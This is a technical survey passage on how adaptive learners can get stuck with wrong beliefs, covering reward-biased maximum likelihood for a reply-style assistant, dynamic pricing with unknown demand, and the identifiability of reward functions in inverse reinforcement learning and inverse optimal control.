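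Petr Mandl showed in 1974 that maximum likelihood finds the truth if any two candidates make different predictions for every action in every state. As Mete, Singh and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning*, this condition is restrictive and rules out every problem with a real conflict between acting well and learning. The example does not meet the condition because both hypotheses predict 0.6 for formal replies. If the false hypothesis predicted 0.7 instead, the responses to formal replies would slowly provide evidence against it, and after a single early disapproval the assistant would return to casual replies in 80 to 90 rounds on average.

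Mandl's condition is stronger than necessary. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) studies bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options whose average rewards it doesn't know. A greedy learner fits a reward function from a known finite class to its data and always takes the option that looks best. The paper shows that such a learner can get stuck if and only if the class contains what it calls a decoy, a false reward function that ranks the wrong option first but gives that option's true average reward. The false hypothesis about the user is a decoy because it wrongly ranks formal replies first but gives their true average reward, 0.6.

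By their result, if a decoy exists, a greedy learner that starts with one sample of each option has a positive, though possibly very small, probability of choosing the decoy's option forever. If no decoy exists, greedy learning has at most logarithmic regret, but the problem is then so easy that any reasonable algorithm succeeds. Decoys exist for almost all problems in several standard classes, including those where reward is linear in an option's features. Greedy learning can do better when the situation varies from round to round and reward is linear in the features of both situation and option, because sufficiently diverse situations lead the learner to try enough different actions. The assistant might benefit in the same way if some conversations called for a casual reply under either hypothesis and the user's reactions in them reflected the same general taste.

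### Patience does not always help

A learner that values information can also stop learning too early. Suppose the assistant starts with equal odds on the two hypotheses and maximises expected approvals, counting each round 10% less than the one before. After two disapprovals of casual replies, the odds are 36 to 1 in favour of the false hypothesis. A third casual reply would lose about 0.19 expected approvals in the current round. Even if that reply settled the question, there is only a 1 in 37 chance that it would lead to a gain of 0.3 approvals in every later round, a discounted total of 2.7. The expected gain is therefore about 0.07, less than the loss, so the best plan is to stop giving casual replies permanently. A run starts with two disapprovals 1% of the time, so at least 1% of runs end in incomplete learning under an optimal plan.

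This was Rothschild's original point about bandit problems, which Easley and Kiefer later generalised. The assistant has only two styles to choose from, so it can't probe by a small amount, but Loertscher and McLennan (2020) showed in *Some People Never Learn, Rationally* that the same thing can happen when actions vary continuously. They considered a planner with one uninformative action and a "critical" belief at which that action looks best. Near this belief the planner chooses nearly uninformative actions, so the closer its belief gets, the more slowly it learns. If each step is equally likely to halve the distance to the critical belief or to increase it by half, the average distance stays the same. But one step of each kind leaves 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 of the original distance, so over many steps the belief almost surely closes in on the critical one. They also proved that such traps persist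 when the planner gives the future a positive but sufficiently small weight.

### Why lasting errors are pessimistic

A consequence of the 1979 theorem suggests a remedy. Let J(π, θ) be the long-run average reward of policy π if θ is true, and let J(θ) be the most any policy can attain. Suppose the estimate has settled on θ*, with π* as its best policy, while the truth is θ₀. Kumar and Becker (1982), in *A new family of optimal adaptive controllers for Markov chains*, compared the estimate with the truth in three steps.

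1. J(θ*) = J(π*, θ*), because π* is the best policy for θ*.
2. J(π*, θ*) = J(π*, θ₀), because under π* the estimate and the truth give the same probabilities, and hence the same average reward.
3. J(π*, θ₀) ≤ J(θ₀), because no policy can do better than the best one.

Together these give J(θ*) ≤ J(θ₀), so an estimate that lasts can understate the attainable reward but can't overstate it. In the example, the attainable approval rate is 0.6 under the false hypothesis and 0.9 under the true one. The same argument, with costs in place of rewards, explains the linear regulator's pessimistic errors. *Optimistic World Models* (2026) applies it to deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network predicts the results of actions.

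Kumar and Becker's remedy is to lean the other way. Instead of the log-likelihood alone, their controller maximises

log-likelihood of θ + α(t)J(θ),

where α(t) grows without bound but more slowly than t. This is reward-biased maximum likelihood, the method that Campi and Kumar later adapted to the linear regulator. Kumar and Becker proved that its long-run average performance equals the best attainable with full knowledge of the system.

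### Why the bias must grow, but slowly

In the example, the true hypothesis has an attainable reward 0.3 higher than the false one, so the bias gives it an advantage of 0.3α(t) on the logarithmic scale. Suppose the user disapproves of the first casual reply. The false hypothesis then leads by ln 6, about 1.79, and the formal replies that follow don't change this lead. The assistant returns to casual replies when 0.3α(t) exceeds 1.79, that is, when α(t) exceeds 5.97. The table shows when that happens for four choices of α. The last column shows the loss the same bias would cause in the opposite case, where the user actually dislikes casual replies.

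| α(t) | Casual replies resume | Expected approvals lost while waiting | Casual replies in 10,000 rounds if the user dislikes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (constant) | never | 0.3 a round, for good | about 3 |
| ln t | round 393 | 117 | about 5 |
| √t | round 36 | 10 | about 40 |
| t | round 6 | 1 | about 4,000 |

The first row shows why α(t) must grow without bound. A constant of 6 would survive one early disapproval but not two in a row, and a long enough run of bad luck would exceed any constant. The last row shows why α(t) must grow more slowly than t. If the user dislikes casual replies, each one adds about 0.75 to the evidence against them, while the bias grows by 0.3 every round. The bias can therefore offset the evidence from casual replies in 40% of rounds forever, losing 0.08 approvals a round. With √t, this share falls towards zero.

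Both conditions serve the same purposes in the general proof. Campi and Kumar explain that, with a finite list of candidates, the likelihood can favor a false candidate over the truth by only a limited amount. A bias that grows without bound eventually outweighs any such advantage, so the estimate can't keep returning to candidates with a lower attainable reward than the truth, and J(θ*) ≥ J(θ₀). Evidence against a candidate that mispredicts its own closed loop grows in proportion to the time the controller spends on it. A bias that grows more slowly than t can't outweigh this evidence indefinitely, so the three steps still hold and J(θ*) ≤ J(θ₀). The two are therefore equal, and π* is optimal for the true system.

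The estimate may still be false. The assistant could never rule out a third hypothesis that assigned 0.9 to casual replies and 0.3 to formal ones if it kept sending casual replies and so learned nothing about formal ones. This does no harm, since casual replies are the right choice under either hypothesis.

### How much the learner loses on the way

An optimal long-run average only guarantees that regret grows more slowly than t. We can bound the loss more tightly in the example, where the assistant sends a formal reply at round t only if the likelihood ratio exceeds e^(0.3α(t)). The ratio's expected value is 1, so the probability of this is at most e^(−0.3α(t)). With α = √t, summing these probabilities gives an expected loss of less than seven approvals over an unlimited run. With α = C ln t, the probability is at most 1/t^(0.3C), and the total is guaranteed to stay finite only if C is above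 10/3. At C = 1, the bound on the loss still grows as t^0.7. A logarithmic bias therefore needs a large enough constant, which depends on how far apart the options are.

Liu, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) worked out this dependence for bandits in general in *Exploration Through Reward Biasing*. They proved that regret is of order log T, the best possible order, if α(t) = C log t and C is large enough. For normally distributed rewards with variance at most σ², C = 256σ²/Δ suffices, where Δ is the gap between the best and second-best options. The learner doesn't know Δ, so they also gave a version that estimates Δ during learning and keeps the logarithmic rate. Under the resulting rule, the learner scores each option by its average reward so far plus α(t)/(2N), where N is the number of times it has tried the option, and takes the option with the highest score. In simulations with ten options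 and gaps as small as 0.01, the method matched or slightly beat the best existing algorithms over 100,000 rounds.

In *Reward-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, Hung, Hsieh and colleagues (2020) studied rewards that are linear in known features, with options whose features may change every round. With α(t) = √t, they achieved regret of order √T log T, the best possible order up to the logarithm. The rate is slower because the gap in value between two options can be arbitrarily small. In *Reward-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Neural Contextual Bandits*, Hung and Hsieh (2022) achieved √T, up to logarithmic factors, with neural networks in place of linear functions.

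Mete and colleagues returned to Markov chains, the original setting, and proved a logarithmic bound there too. The bound holds only if the learner knows which transitions are impossible and a lower limit on the probability of the others. It also grows with at least the fifth power of the number of states, so it is not very informative for large systems.

### What the guarantees assume

These results assume that the truth is in the learner's model class. The 1982 controller's class was a finite list. *Optimal adaptive controllers for unknown Markov chains* (Kumar and Lin, 1982) soon reduced the required prior knowledge to a list of impossible transitions, but the system still had to be a Markov chain whose states the controller observes. Infinite classes are harder because the false candidates' combined lead may have no upper limit.

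The remedy can fail if the truth is outside the class. Suppose the user actually approves of casual replies 65% of the time and of formal ones 60% of the time, while the assistant still considers only 0.9 and 0.4 for casual replies. Casual is the better style, but each casual reply shifts the evidence by about 0.1, on average, towards the hypothesis that the user dislikes them. Because of the bias, the assistant keeps returning to casual replies, but in an ever smaller share of rounds, and it ends up sending almost only formal ones. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021), in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, showed that Bayesian learners in such cases can settle only on uniform Berk–Nash equilibria. These are, roughly, actions that look best under the models that best fit the data those actions produce.

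The guarantees also require the unknown to stay fixed, but users' tastes may change. Suppose the user dislikes casual replies at first, and by round 10,000 the evidence against them just balances the bias. One more disapproval then postpones the next casual reply by about 1,200 rounds if α = √t, and until about round 3.9 million if α = ln t. If the user came to like casual replies in the meantime, the assistant wouldn't notice. Keskin and Zeevi studied a certainty-equivalent learner with a continuous range of actions and one unknown, and found that fluctuations in the unknown don't by themselves prevent incomplete learning. The learner can escape if the unknown drifts away from the uninformative point fast enough. It can also escape by limiting its memory to a window of past data that it adjusts as it goes, whether the unknown is fixed or changes slowly. If the assistant forgot the early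 disapproval, the two hypotheses would be equally well supported again, and it would try casual replies again.

Kumar and Becker's second step also assumes that the reward depends only on states and actions the controller observes, so two hypotheses that make the same predictions under a policy assign it the same reward. This assumption matters when the unknown is a person's wish. It holds in the example because approval is itself the reward, but the step would fail if approval were only a sign of what the user values. A false hypothesis could then predict the same approvals as the true one but assign formal replies a value of 1 to the user, more than the 0.9 attainable with casual ones. The user's reactions could not distinguish the two hypotheses, and the growing bias would increasingly favour the false one.

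## A seller learning what customers will pay

A shop that sets prices and counts sales is learning about its customers' preferences. Each customer has a willingness to pay, the highest price at which they would still buy, and a sale shows only that it is at least as high as the price charged. Every price is therefore both a business decision and an experiment. Because the seller's reward is revenue, the seller can learn what people want without aiming to serve them better.

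### Two demand curves that cross

Suppose ten people visit a shop each day, and their willingness to pay ranges evenly from 0 to 10. At a price p, 10 − p of them buy on average. Revenue is p(10 − p), which peaks at 25 when the price is 5. The owner counts sales but not visitors, and believes that twelve people come each day and would pay between 0 and 8. Under this belief, demand is 12 − 1.5p and the best price is 4.

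| Price | Actual average sales | Sales the owner expects | Actual revenue | Revenue the owner expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 7.5 | 21 | 22.5 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 24 | 24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.5 | 25 | 22.5 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 24 | 18 |

The two curves cross at a price of 4. A certainty-equivalent owner charges 4, expects to sell 6, and sells 6 on average. The shop earns 24 a day, and the owner never learns that 25 is possible. This is another case of incomplete learning, with a pessimistic error, as the general theorem on such traps requires.

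The same thing can happen at other prices. For any price q between 0 and 10, the demand line with intercept 2(10 − q) and slope −(10 − q)/q makes q the best price and correctly predicts sales there. At q = 6, for example, the line is 8 − 0.67p. Sales at any of these prices can therefore confirm the belief that led the seller to choose it, but that belief is true only when the price is 5.

Den Boer and Zwart (2014), in *Simultaneously Learning and Optimizing Using Controlled Variance Pricing*, contrast this with steering sales to a fixed target, which resembles minimum-variance control. If the owner only wanted to sell 6 units a day, and sales at the chosen price matched the owner's prediction, that price would already be right. But the price that maximises revenue also depends on how fast sales fall as the price rises, which the owner can't learn from sales at a single price.

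### How often a seller gets stuck

In *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010) studied a seller who knows that one of two demand curves is true. After each customer, the seller updates the probabilities of the two curves and charges the price with the highest expected revenue from the next customer. A price is uninformative if both curves predict the same chance of a sale.

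In the main example from Harrison and his co-authors, the chance of a sale at price p is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p. The best prices for these two curves are 0.78 and 1.33, and the curves cross at a price of 1, where half the customers buy in either case. The seller charges 1 when it assigns the second curve a probability of two thirds. They proved that, with linear curves, the seller's belief can approach that probability but never cross it.

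A seller who starts with even odds on the two curves ends up either certain of the first or stuck assigning a probability of two thirds to the second. Bayesian beliefs don't drift on average, so the final probability of the second curve must average one half, which means three quarters of runs end up stuck. These include every run in which the second curve is true and half of those in which the first is. A price of 1 earns about 8% less than the best price under the first curve and 6% less under the second. In simulations, the average loss after 500 customers equaled 27.4 periods of ideal profit and was still growing steadily.

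Some pairs of crossing curves don't cause this problem. In an example with two S-shaped curves, expected revenue has two peaks, and the seller's preferred price jumps from 0.87 to 3.12 as the belief changes. The preferred price is never the uninformative price of 0.95, and the loss levelled off at about 3.8 periods of profit.

For the linear example, Harrison and colleagues tested two remedies. The first forbids prices close to the uninformative price, and the second switches to a test price when the belief is near the critical value. They proved that both keep the total loss below a fixed limit, however long the selling continues. With the best settings they tried, the total loss was about seven periods of profit for the first remedy and four for the second.

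These remedies are cheap because the crossing price is not the best price under either curve, so the owner loses no money in the long run by avoiding it. An owner who considers every possible demand line can't rely on this, because some false lines cross the true line at the true line's best price.

### How much the price must vary

Den Boer and Zwart proved that, for such an owner, certainty-equivalent pricing has a positive probability of never converging to the best price, assuming linear demand and normally distributed noise. Their proof uses runs in which the seller charges the highest permitted price forever. Such runs may be very rare, and a manager who saw this happen would raise the limit. But their simulations suggest that prices can also settle inside the permitted range, and that the price they settle on is practically always wrong.

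Their remedy, controlled variance pricing, adds a "taboo interval" around the average of all past prices. The seller charges the certainty-equivalent price unless it falls inside the interval, and then must choose a price outside it. If the average is 4 and the interval runs from 3.5 to 4.5, the shop owner might charge 4.5. The owner's belief predicts sales of 5.25 at that price, but average sales are actually 5.5, so the owner can start to detect the error. The interval shrinks over time, which lets prices converge to the best one. For a broad class of demand curves with two unknown parameters, den Boer and Zwart proved that regret grows no faster than T^(1/2+ε), for any ε above zero.

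A rough calculation shows why regret can't grow much more slowly than this. If a demand line agrees with the true one at the best price of 5 but is steeper by δ, its predicted sales at price p differ from the true ones by δ(p − 5). The revenue lost by charging p is (p − 5)². The information about δ and the total loss therefore both depend on the sum of (p − 5)² over the prices charged, just as for the regulator with costly effort.

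Suppose the noise in daily sales has variance 1 and the owner loses R in total over T days. The error in the estimated slope is then typically at least 1/√R. An error of δ in the slope shifts the chosen price by about 2.5δ, which costs 6.25δ² a day. Over T days, this adds up to at least about 6.25T/R. Since this can't exceed the total loss R, R must be at least about 2.5√T. Over 10,000 days, the owner therefore loses at least about 250, or ten days' revenue, whereas staying at a price of 4 would cost 10,000.

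Keskin and Zeevi (2014), in *Dynamic Pricing with an Unknown Demand Model*, proved that no pricing policy can beat order √T in the worst case when demand is linear and both its intercept and slope are unknown. They also gave two conditions that together keep regret within order √T log T:

- The squared deviations of past prices from their average must add up to at least a constant times √t by every period t.
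- The squared departures from the certainty-equivalent price must add up to no more than a constant times √t.

A seller can meet both conditions by keeping the price in each period t at least κt^(−1/4) away from the average of past prices, where κ is a constant. Alternatively, the seller can charge each of two fixed test prices about κ√t times in the first t periods. With κ = 1, the seller would charge each test price about 100 times in 10,000 periods.

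Keskin and Zeevi also simulated policies that varied prices too little or too much. When the sum of squared deviations was held above a bound growing as √t, regret grew as √T. With a bound growing as t^(3/4), which forces too much variation, regret grew as T^0.70. Slower-growing bounds allowed too little variation, and regret grew as T^0.64 with a bound of t^(1/4) and as T^0.80 with a bound of log t. A seller with several products must also vary their prices in different directions. Raising and lowering them all together would reveal only a relation among the unknowns, as with the lamp whose two controls always moved together.

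### What a seller may already know

A bank that has charged the same interest rate for years knows the demand at that rate very well. Keskin and Zeevi showed that if a seller knows the average demand at one price, and that price is not the best one, the lowest achievable regret falls to order log T. Suppose the shop owner knows that a price of 4 sells 6 units. Then only the slope is unknown, and charging any other price, including the best one, provides information about it.

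Even so, certainty equivalence can fail here, because an owner who believes the slope is −1.5 will keep charging 4. In Keskin and Zeevi's simulation of such a case over a million periods, regret grew linearly under certainty-equivalent pricing and logarithmically under a policy that forced a little price variation.

Counting visitors would help the owner more. If ten people visit, all ten would take the product if it were free, and this together with sales of 6 at a price of 4 fixes the whole demand line. The only uninformative price is then zero, which no seller who wants revenue would charge, so certainty equivalence can't get stuck.

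Knowing the price coefficient, which is how strongly sales respond to price, also removes the trap. If the owner knows that each extra unit of price loses one sale, sales of 6 at a price of 4 imply a demand curve of 10 − p, and the owner doesn't need to experiment. *On Dynamic Pricing with Covariates* (Wang, Talluri and Li, 2021) compares the assumptions of earlier studies, and every logarithmic bound in the comparison relies on a known price coefficient or known demand at one price.

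When the seller sees only whether each customer buys, the spread of customers' valuations matters too. In *Logarithmic Regret in Feature-based Dynamic Pricing*, Xu and Wang (2021) modelled a customer's valuation as a linear function of known features plus noise. If the seller knows the distribution of the noise, maximum-likelihood estimation followed by certainty-equivalent pricing achieves regret of order log T. If the seller knows that the noise is normal but not its standard deviation, regret of order √T is unavoidable, even if the average valuation is known. A price equal to the average valuation sells half the time whatever the spread, so sales at that price give no information about the spread. That price is also the best one when the standard deviation is about 0.8 times the average.

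### When prices move by themselves

A seller's best price often changes with circumstances, but this variation doesn't always help the seller learn. In *Dynamic Pricing in High-dimensions* (2016), a seller whose products have varying features faces no uninformative price, and regret is logarithmic. In *Multi-Product Dynamic Pricing in High-Dimensions with Heterogeneous Price Sensitivity* (2019), where customers' sensitivity to price is also unknown, uninformative prices exist and the √T bound returns.

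Suppose demand at the shop also depends on the weather, x, and is really 10 + 2x − p. An owner who believes it is 12 + 2.4x − 1.5p charges 4 + 0.8x and expects to sell 6 + 1.2x, which is what the shop sells on average. The price changes every day, but only with the weather, so the data never contradict the false belief. The regulator had the same problem when its input varied only with the state.

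Limited stock works better because it changes the price without changing demand. If the shop can sell each unit for 2 later in the season, selling one now effectively costs it 2. An owner who believes demand is 12 − 1.5p then charges 5 instead of 4 and expects to sell 4.5 units. The shop actually sells 5, which reveals the error.

Den Boer and Zwart, in *Dynamic Pricing and Learning with Finite Inventories*, studied this effect for goods such as hotel rooms, whose fixed stock expires at the end of each season. The best price depends on how much stock and time remain, so a certainty-equivalent seller keeps changing it. With at most a small adjustment in the last period of a season, this seller has regret of order log² T over T seasons, compared with √T when stock is unlimited. The result suits small stocks and short seasons. When stock and demand are very large, certainty equivalence appears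 to vary prices too little.

The best price also varies when customers remember earlier prices, but the seller then has more to learn. In *Learning to Price with Reference Effects* (Kazerouni and Van Roy, 2017), demand depends on earlier prices as well as the current one, so the best plan varies the price during a season. A sale may be due to the current price or to how it compares with earlier ones, and choosing each test price independently may not be enough to learn how customers respond to a sequence. Their method therefore plans each season's prices together, and in their simulations it performed well compared with simpler ways of exploring.

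### A florist that stops advertising

*Learning to bid and bundle* (Mohammadi, November 2026), a simulation study, shows that a seller using certainty equivalence can learn unaided but can also get stuck. The seller is an online florist with 15 bouquets to sell in a season of 20 periods. In each period, the florist chooses how much to bid for a click on a search advertisement and how much to discount a bouquet bought with a vase. The florist doesn't know how clicks respond to bids, how much shoppers will pay or how widely they differ, and considers 125 combinations of these unknowns. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from a real retailer.

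Mohammadi compared certainty equivalence with posterior sampling. Certainty equivalence plans each season using average predictions under the current belief. Posterior sampling draws one of the 125 combinations at random in each period, according to its current probability, and acts as if it were true. The table gives average regret in dollars over 500 seasons, for three particular markets and for markets drawn at random from the florist's initial belief.

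| Market | Certainty equivalence | Sampling agent |
|---|---|---|
| Strong demand (baseline) | 11.4 | 25.4 |
| Low average willingness to pay | 349.2 | 91.3 |
| Little variation among shoppers | 723.7 | 160.7 |
| Average over random markets | 74.0 | 33.6 |

In the strong market, where a fully informed florist earns $804.3 a season, both losses are tiny. Certainty equivalence does better there because its plan already turns bids on and off depending on stock and time, so it learns about clicks without paying for experiments. The sampling agent never identifies this market completely either, but it doesn't need to, because ten of the 25 candidate descriptions of shoppers predict the same choices and lead to the same plan.

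In a separate test, Mohammadi gave the florist a badly wrong initial belief, a 98% probability that no affordable bid could increase clicks. In fact, clicks were cheap and bidding readily increased them. Under certainty equivalence, the best bid was zero. Without a bid, the florist receives only the visitors who would have come anyway, so it learned nothing about paid clicks. It never bid in 200 runs of 1,000 seasons each, and lost $464.9 a season, more than half of the attainable revenue.

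The sampling agent has a 2% chance of drawing a responsive click curve in each period, or about one in three over a season. It placed its first bid in season 2.9 on average and lost $2,004 in total. A version that drew only once per season took 50.9 seasons to place a bid and lost $23,210. Escape is easier here than in the pricing problem because a single positive bid provides information about clicks. But if the pessimistic belief is right, sampling makes the florist pay for useless bids.

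Price variation can also change how customers behave. In another experiment, shoppers who saw the discount fall below its recent level could wait for it to recover, and the florist recorded those who waited as lost sales. In the market with low average willingness to pay, when shoppers valued a purchase one period later at 90% of a purchase now, the sampling agent assigned a probability of only 0.29 to the true description of shoppers after 300 seasons. Its revenue was 79.5% of what a fully informed florist would earn if nobody waited. A learner that could change the discount only between seasons earned 94.1% and identified the shoppers correctly.

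## Inferring a person's goal from demonstrations across tasks

A driver steering or a tenant adjusting the heating can reveal more about what they want than a customer who only accepts or refuses a shop's price. Here the person is the controller, and the system tries to infer the reward function behind their choices. Computer scientists call this inverse reinforcement learning, and control theorists call it inverse optimal control. The system usually knows how the environment responds to actions and assumes that the person acts optimally, or nearly so. The person simply does the task, whereas in an assistance game the person knows that the system is learning and so can help it learn.

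Inferring a person's reward function from demonstrations is difficult because many reward functions fit the same demonstrations. Even a reward that is the same everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good.

### What demonstrations leave open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which reward functions remain indistinguishable even with unlimited data. By their test, this ambiguity does not matter for a given use if all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same result.

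The least obvious ambiguity is potential shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999. It gives each state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where the discount factor γ is the present value of one point of reward received a step later. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a park has a potential of 10, while everywhere else has zero. Entering the park then earns 9 extra points, and leaving it loses 10. If the person leaves at the next step, that loss is worth 9 at the time of entry, so the two cancel. If the person never leaves, each further step loses 1 point, and these losses also have a present value of 9. No plan gains anything, so a person with the extra points behaves the same as one without them.

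Adding a constant to the reward at every step is a special case of potential shaping if the task never ends. If the person's actions affect when the task ends, a constant bonus gives them a reason to delay, so it can change their behaviour.

The table lists five changes to a reward function that can leave the demonstrated behaviour as it was.

| Change to the reward function | Harmless for | Can be harmful for |
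|---|---|---|
| Adding a constant to every step | choosing actions in tasks that never end | tasks whose length depends on the actions |
| Multiplying by a positive number | choosing actions by this reward alone | weighing it against money or another person's reward |
| Potential shaping | choosing actions, even if the environment changes | reading off what the person values at each step |
| Redistributing reward among an action's possible results | choosing actions while the odds stay the same | choosing actions once the odds change |
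| Changing rewards in situations the person never enters | repeating the demonstrated behaviour | acting in those situations |

A diner's order illustrates the fourth row. The diner chooses a surprise menu, with equal odds of fish or meat, over a fixed menu worth 3. The diner may value fish and meat at 4 each, or fish at 10 and meat at −2. The surprise menu is worth 4 on average in both cases, so the order doesn't reveal which is true. If the kitchen starts serving meat 90% of the time, the surprise menu is still worth 4 in the first case but only −0.8 in the second. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that if the data don't rule out shifting reward between an action's outcomes while keeping its average the same, they allow any value at all for every action whose odds have changed. The result requires rewards that can vary with an action's outcome, because a reward that depends only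 on the state and the action can't be shifted between outcomes.

Imperfect behaviour can reveal more than perfect behaviour. If a person chooses better actions more often, with probabilities that follow a known formula like the Bradley–Terry model, the frequencies show how much better one action is than another, which fixes the scale. Perfectly consistent comparisons give only an order. A person who ranks a above b above c may value them at 10, 9 and 0 or at 10, 1 and 0, but would prefer b to an even chance of a or c only in the first case. Skalse and colleagues therefore found that noiseless comparisons are not enough to find the best policy when outcomes are random. Most of the other data sources they studied are enough if the environment does not change, but they have similar gaps in what they reveal, so combining them helps little unless the data come from several environments.

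### Reading a cost from corrections

In the linear-quadratic version of the problem, the person's cost is a weighted sum of squared errors and squared effort. Suppose a tenant can make one last correction to the temperature and humidity of a room. For each of the two, let x be the error, u the correction, and q the weight of the remaining error relative to effort. The tenant minimises q(x + u)² + u², which gives

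u = −qx/(1 + q).

Doubling every weight, including that of effort, wouldn't change what the tenant does, so researchers often fix the weight of effort at 1. Then if the room is 4 degrees too warm and the tenant lowers the temperature by 3, q must be 3. If the humidity is already right, the tenant leaves it alone whatever its weight is, so a system that only sees demonstrations starting at the right humidity can't learn how much the tenant cares about it. If the tenant also minds the two errors occurring together, there is a third weight to learn. One starting point then gives two equations for three unknowns, and adding a second determines all three weights, provided it isn't a multiple of the first.

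Zhang, Umenberger and Hu (2018), in *Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control for Discrete-Time Linear Systems*, proved that the weights on the errors are unique when a person plans over a fixed and sufficiently long period, under standard conditions on the system. The proof requires the person's rule at every step to be known. For a limited number of exact demonstrations, they gave a rank test on a matrix built from the states the person passes through. With two states, one control and four points in time, passing the test takes at least two demonstrations.

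In *Statistically consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time indefinite linear-quadratic systems*, Zhang and Ringh (2022) allowed for random disturbances and noisy measurements. They required that starting states can lie in any direction from the origin, a condition they describe as persistent excitation. Under this and some milder conditions, their estimate converges to the true cost function as the number of demonstrations grows.

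The fixed planning period also matters. Suppose two drivers each control a cart with position p and speed v. At each step the position becomes p + v, and the driver changes the speed by u. One driver minimises the total of p² + u² over all steps, and the other minimises the total of (p + v)² + u², which penalises the position one step later. Over an endless run, the two totals differ only by the square of the starting position, which no action can change, so both drive identically from every starting point. This is potential shaping again. If both plan for a fixed number of steps, only the second driver cares where the cart ends up after the last step, so their final corrections differ. They would also drive differently in a cart that moves 2v per step, because (p + v)² would no longer penalise its next position.

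*Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators* (2023) sharply contrasts long-run averages with fixed planning periods. A similar limit applies to people who plan several steps ahead, carry out only the first and then plan again. *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (2026) points out that such a person applies the same rule at every step. With two states, one control and a purely quadratic cost, that rule contains only two numbers, so the system can't determine three unknown weights from it, whichever states it observes. *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse Linear Quadratic Regulation* (2026) gives identifiability conditions for the harder case in which the system doesn't know the dynamics either.

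### Choosing the tasks

A system that can choose the person's tasks can vary them to learn more about the person's goal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguished ambiguities that never affect behaviour, such as the scale of the rewards, from those that a different environment could resolve. In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest route to a square x. It may value only x, or it may also value a square y that it passes on the way. If new walls put x 11 steps away and the agent goes to y, 4 steps away, it must value y too. With a discount factor of 0.8, the seven extra steps reduce the value of x to 21%, so y must be worth at least 21% as much as x.

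Amin and Singh first considered a learner that can build any environment. It finds the best and worst states by having the agent choose between pairs of states. For every other state, it offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds to find where the agent's choice changes. One environment can present such a choice in every state at once, so the number of environments needed grows only as log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error.

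The adjustment is a bisection, as an example with two rooms shows. A person can work in room A or room B and values B over A by d minutes of walking. The system's initial range for d is −10 to 10. The system can rearrange the building so that B is c minutes further away than A, and the person then chooses B if d exceeds c. In this example, d is 3.3, and the system always sets c to the midpoint of the range that is still possible.

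| Layout | Extra walk to B, c | Choice | Remaining range for d | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | B | 0 to 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | A | 0 to 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 2.5 | B | 2.5 to 5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 3.75 | A | 2.5 to 3.75 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 3.125 | B | 3.125 to 3.75 | 0.625 |
| 10 | 3.301 | A | 3.281 to 3.301 | 0.02 |

Each layout halves the range, so ten of them reduce its width from 20 to 20/1,024, or about 0.02. Repeating the first layout ten times would leave a width of 10. Ten random layouts would leave about 3.6 on average, and it would take about 2,000 of them to reach 0.02. Chosen layouts do much better than random ones because each depends on the earlier answers. Treating task choice as a form of excitation is an inference, but the parallel with the regulator is close: repeating one layout is like keeping one feedback rule, and using random layouts is like adding a random signal.

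This speed requires the person never to choose wrongly, since one mistake would permanently exclude the true value. If the person instead follows the Bradley–Terry model, with values in minutes, estimating d to a standard error of 0.01 takes about 40,000 choices, even with layouts very close to d. But the layout no longer has to change. At c = 0 the person chooses B 96% of the time, and that frequency alone identifies d, although reaching the same accuracy takes about seven times as many choices.

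Experimenters can rarely build whatever environment they like. For choosing from a limited set, Amin and Singh proposed picking the environment whose least informative outcome would still rule out the most reward functions. They proved that this strategy is nearly as good as the best possible one if it may use more environments by a logarithmic factor. Their simulations used a ten-by-ten grid in which one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. They tried more than a thousand combinations of a single maze and a fitting method, and even with the best combination, the error on the worst square averaged above 5.

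### Demonstrations only after mistakes

An assistant often cannot choose its tasks. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies a system that acts for a person in one task after another. Each task has its own known reward, such as one for parking a car, and the person adds an unknown reward that is the same in every task, such as one for being considerate to other drivers. The known reward fixes the scale of the unknown one. Demonstrations across all possible tasks would determine the unknown reward up to an added constant, which does not change which actions are best.

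In each task, the system proposes a policy. If its expected loss is at most ε, the person accepts it and the system learns nothing more. If the loss is larger, this counts as a mistake and the person demonstrates the best behaviour. The system keeps an ellipsoid of reward functions that could still be true, and always acts as if the one at the centre were true. After a mistake, the demonstration rules out half of the ellipsoid, and the system encloses the remaining half in a smaller one.

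This method makes at most 2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε) mistakes when there are d unknown values between −1 and 1, however many tasks it is given. For ten unknowns and ε = 0.01, that is about 1,570 mistakes. If the system chooses the tasks, the number of demonstrations it needs grows only as log(1/ε). Seven are enough to learn all ten values to within 0.01, because each task can halve the possible range of every value at once. When the system doesn't choose the tasks, they may test only one value at a time, and Amin, Jiang and Singh proved that such a sequence can force any algorithm to make on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes.

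The example of the two rooms shows why the system may never learn the reward, and why this need not matter. Suppose the system knows only that d lies between 0 and 10, so it acts as if d were 5. As long as c is zero in each task, it goes to B, which is right, and learns nothing more about d. If c is 4 in a later task, the system still goes to B, but the person would have preferred A by 0.7 minutes. The person demonstrates this preference, and the system learns that d is below 4.

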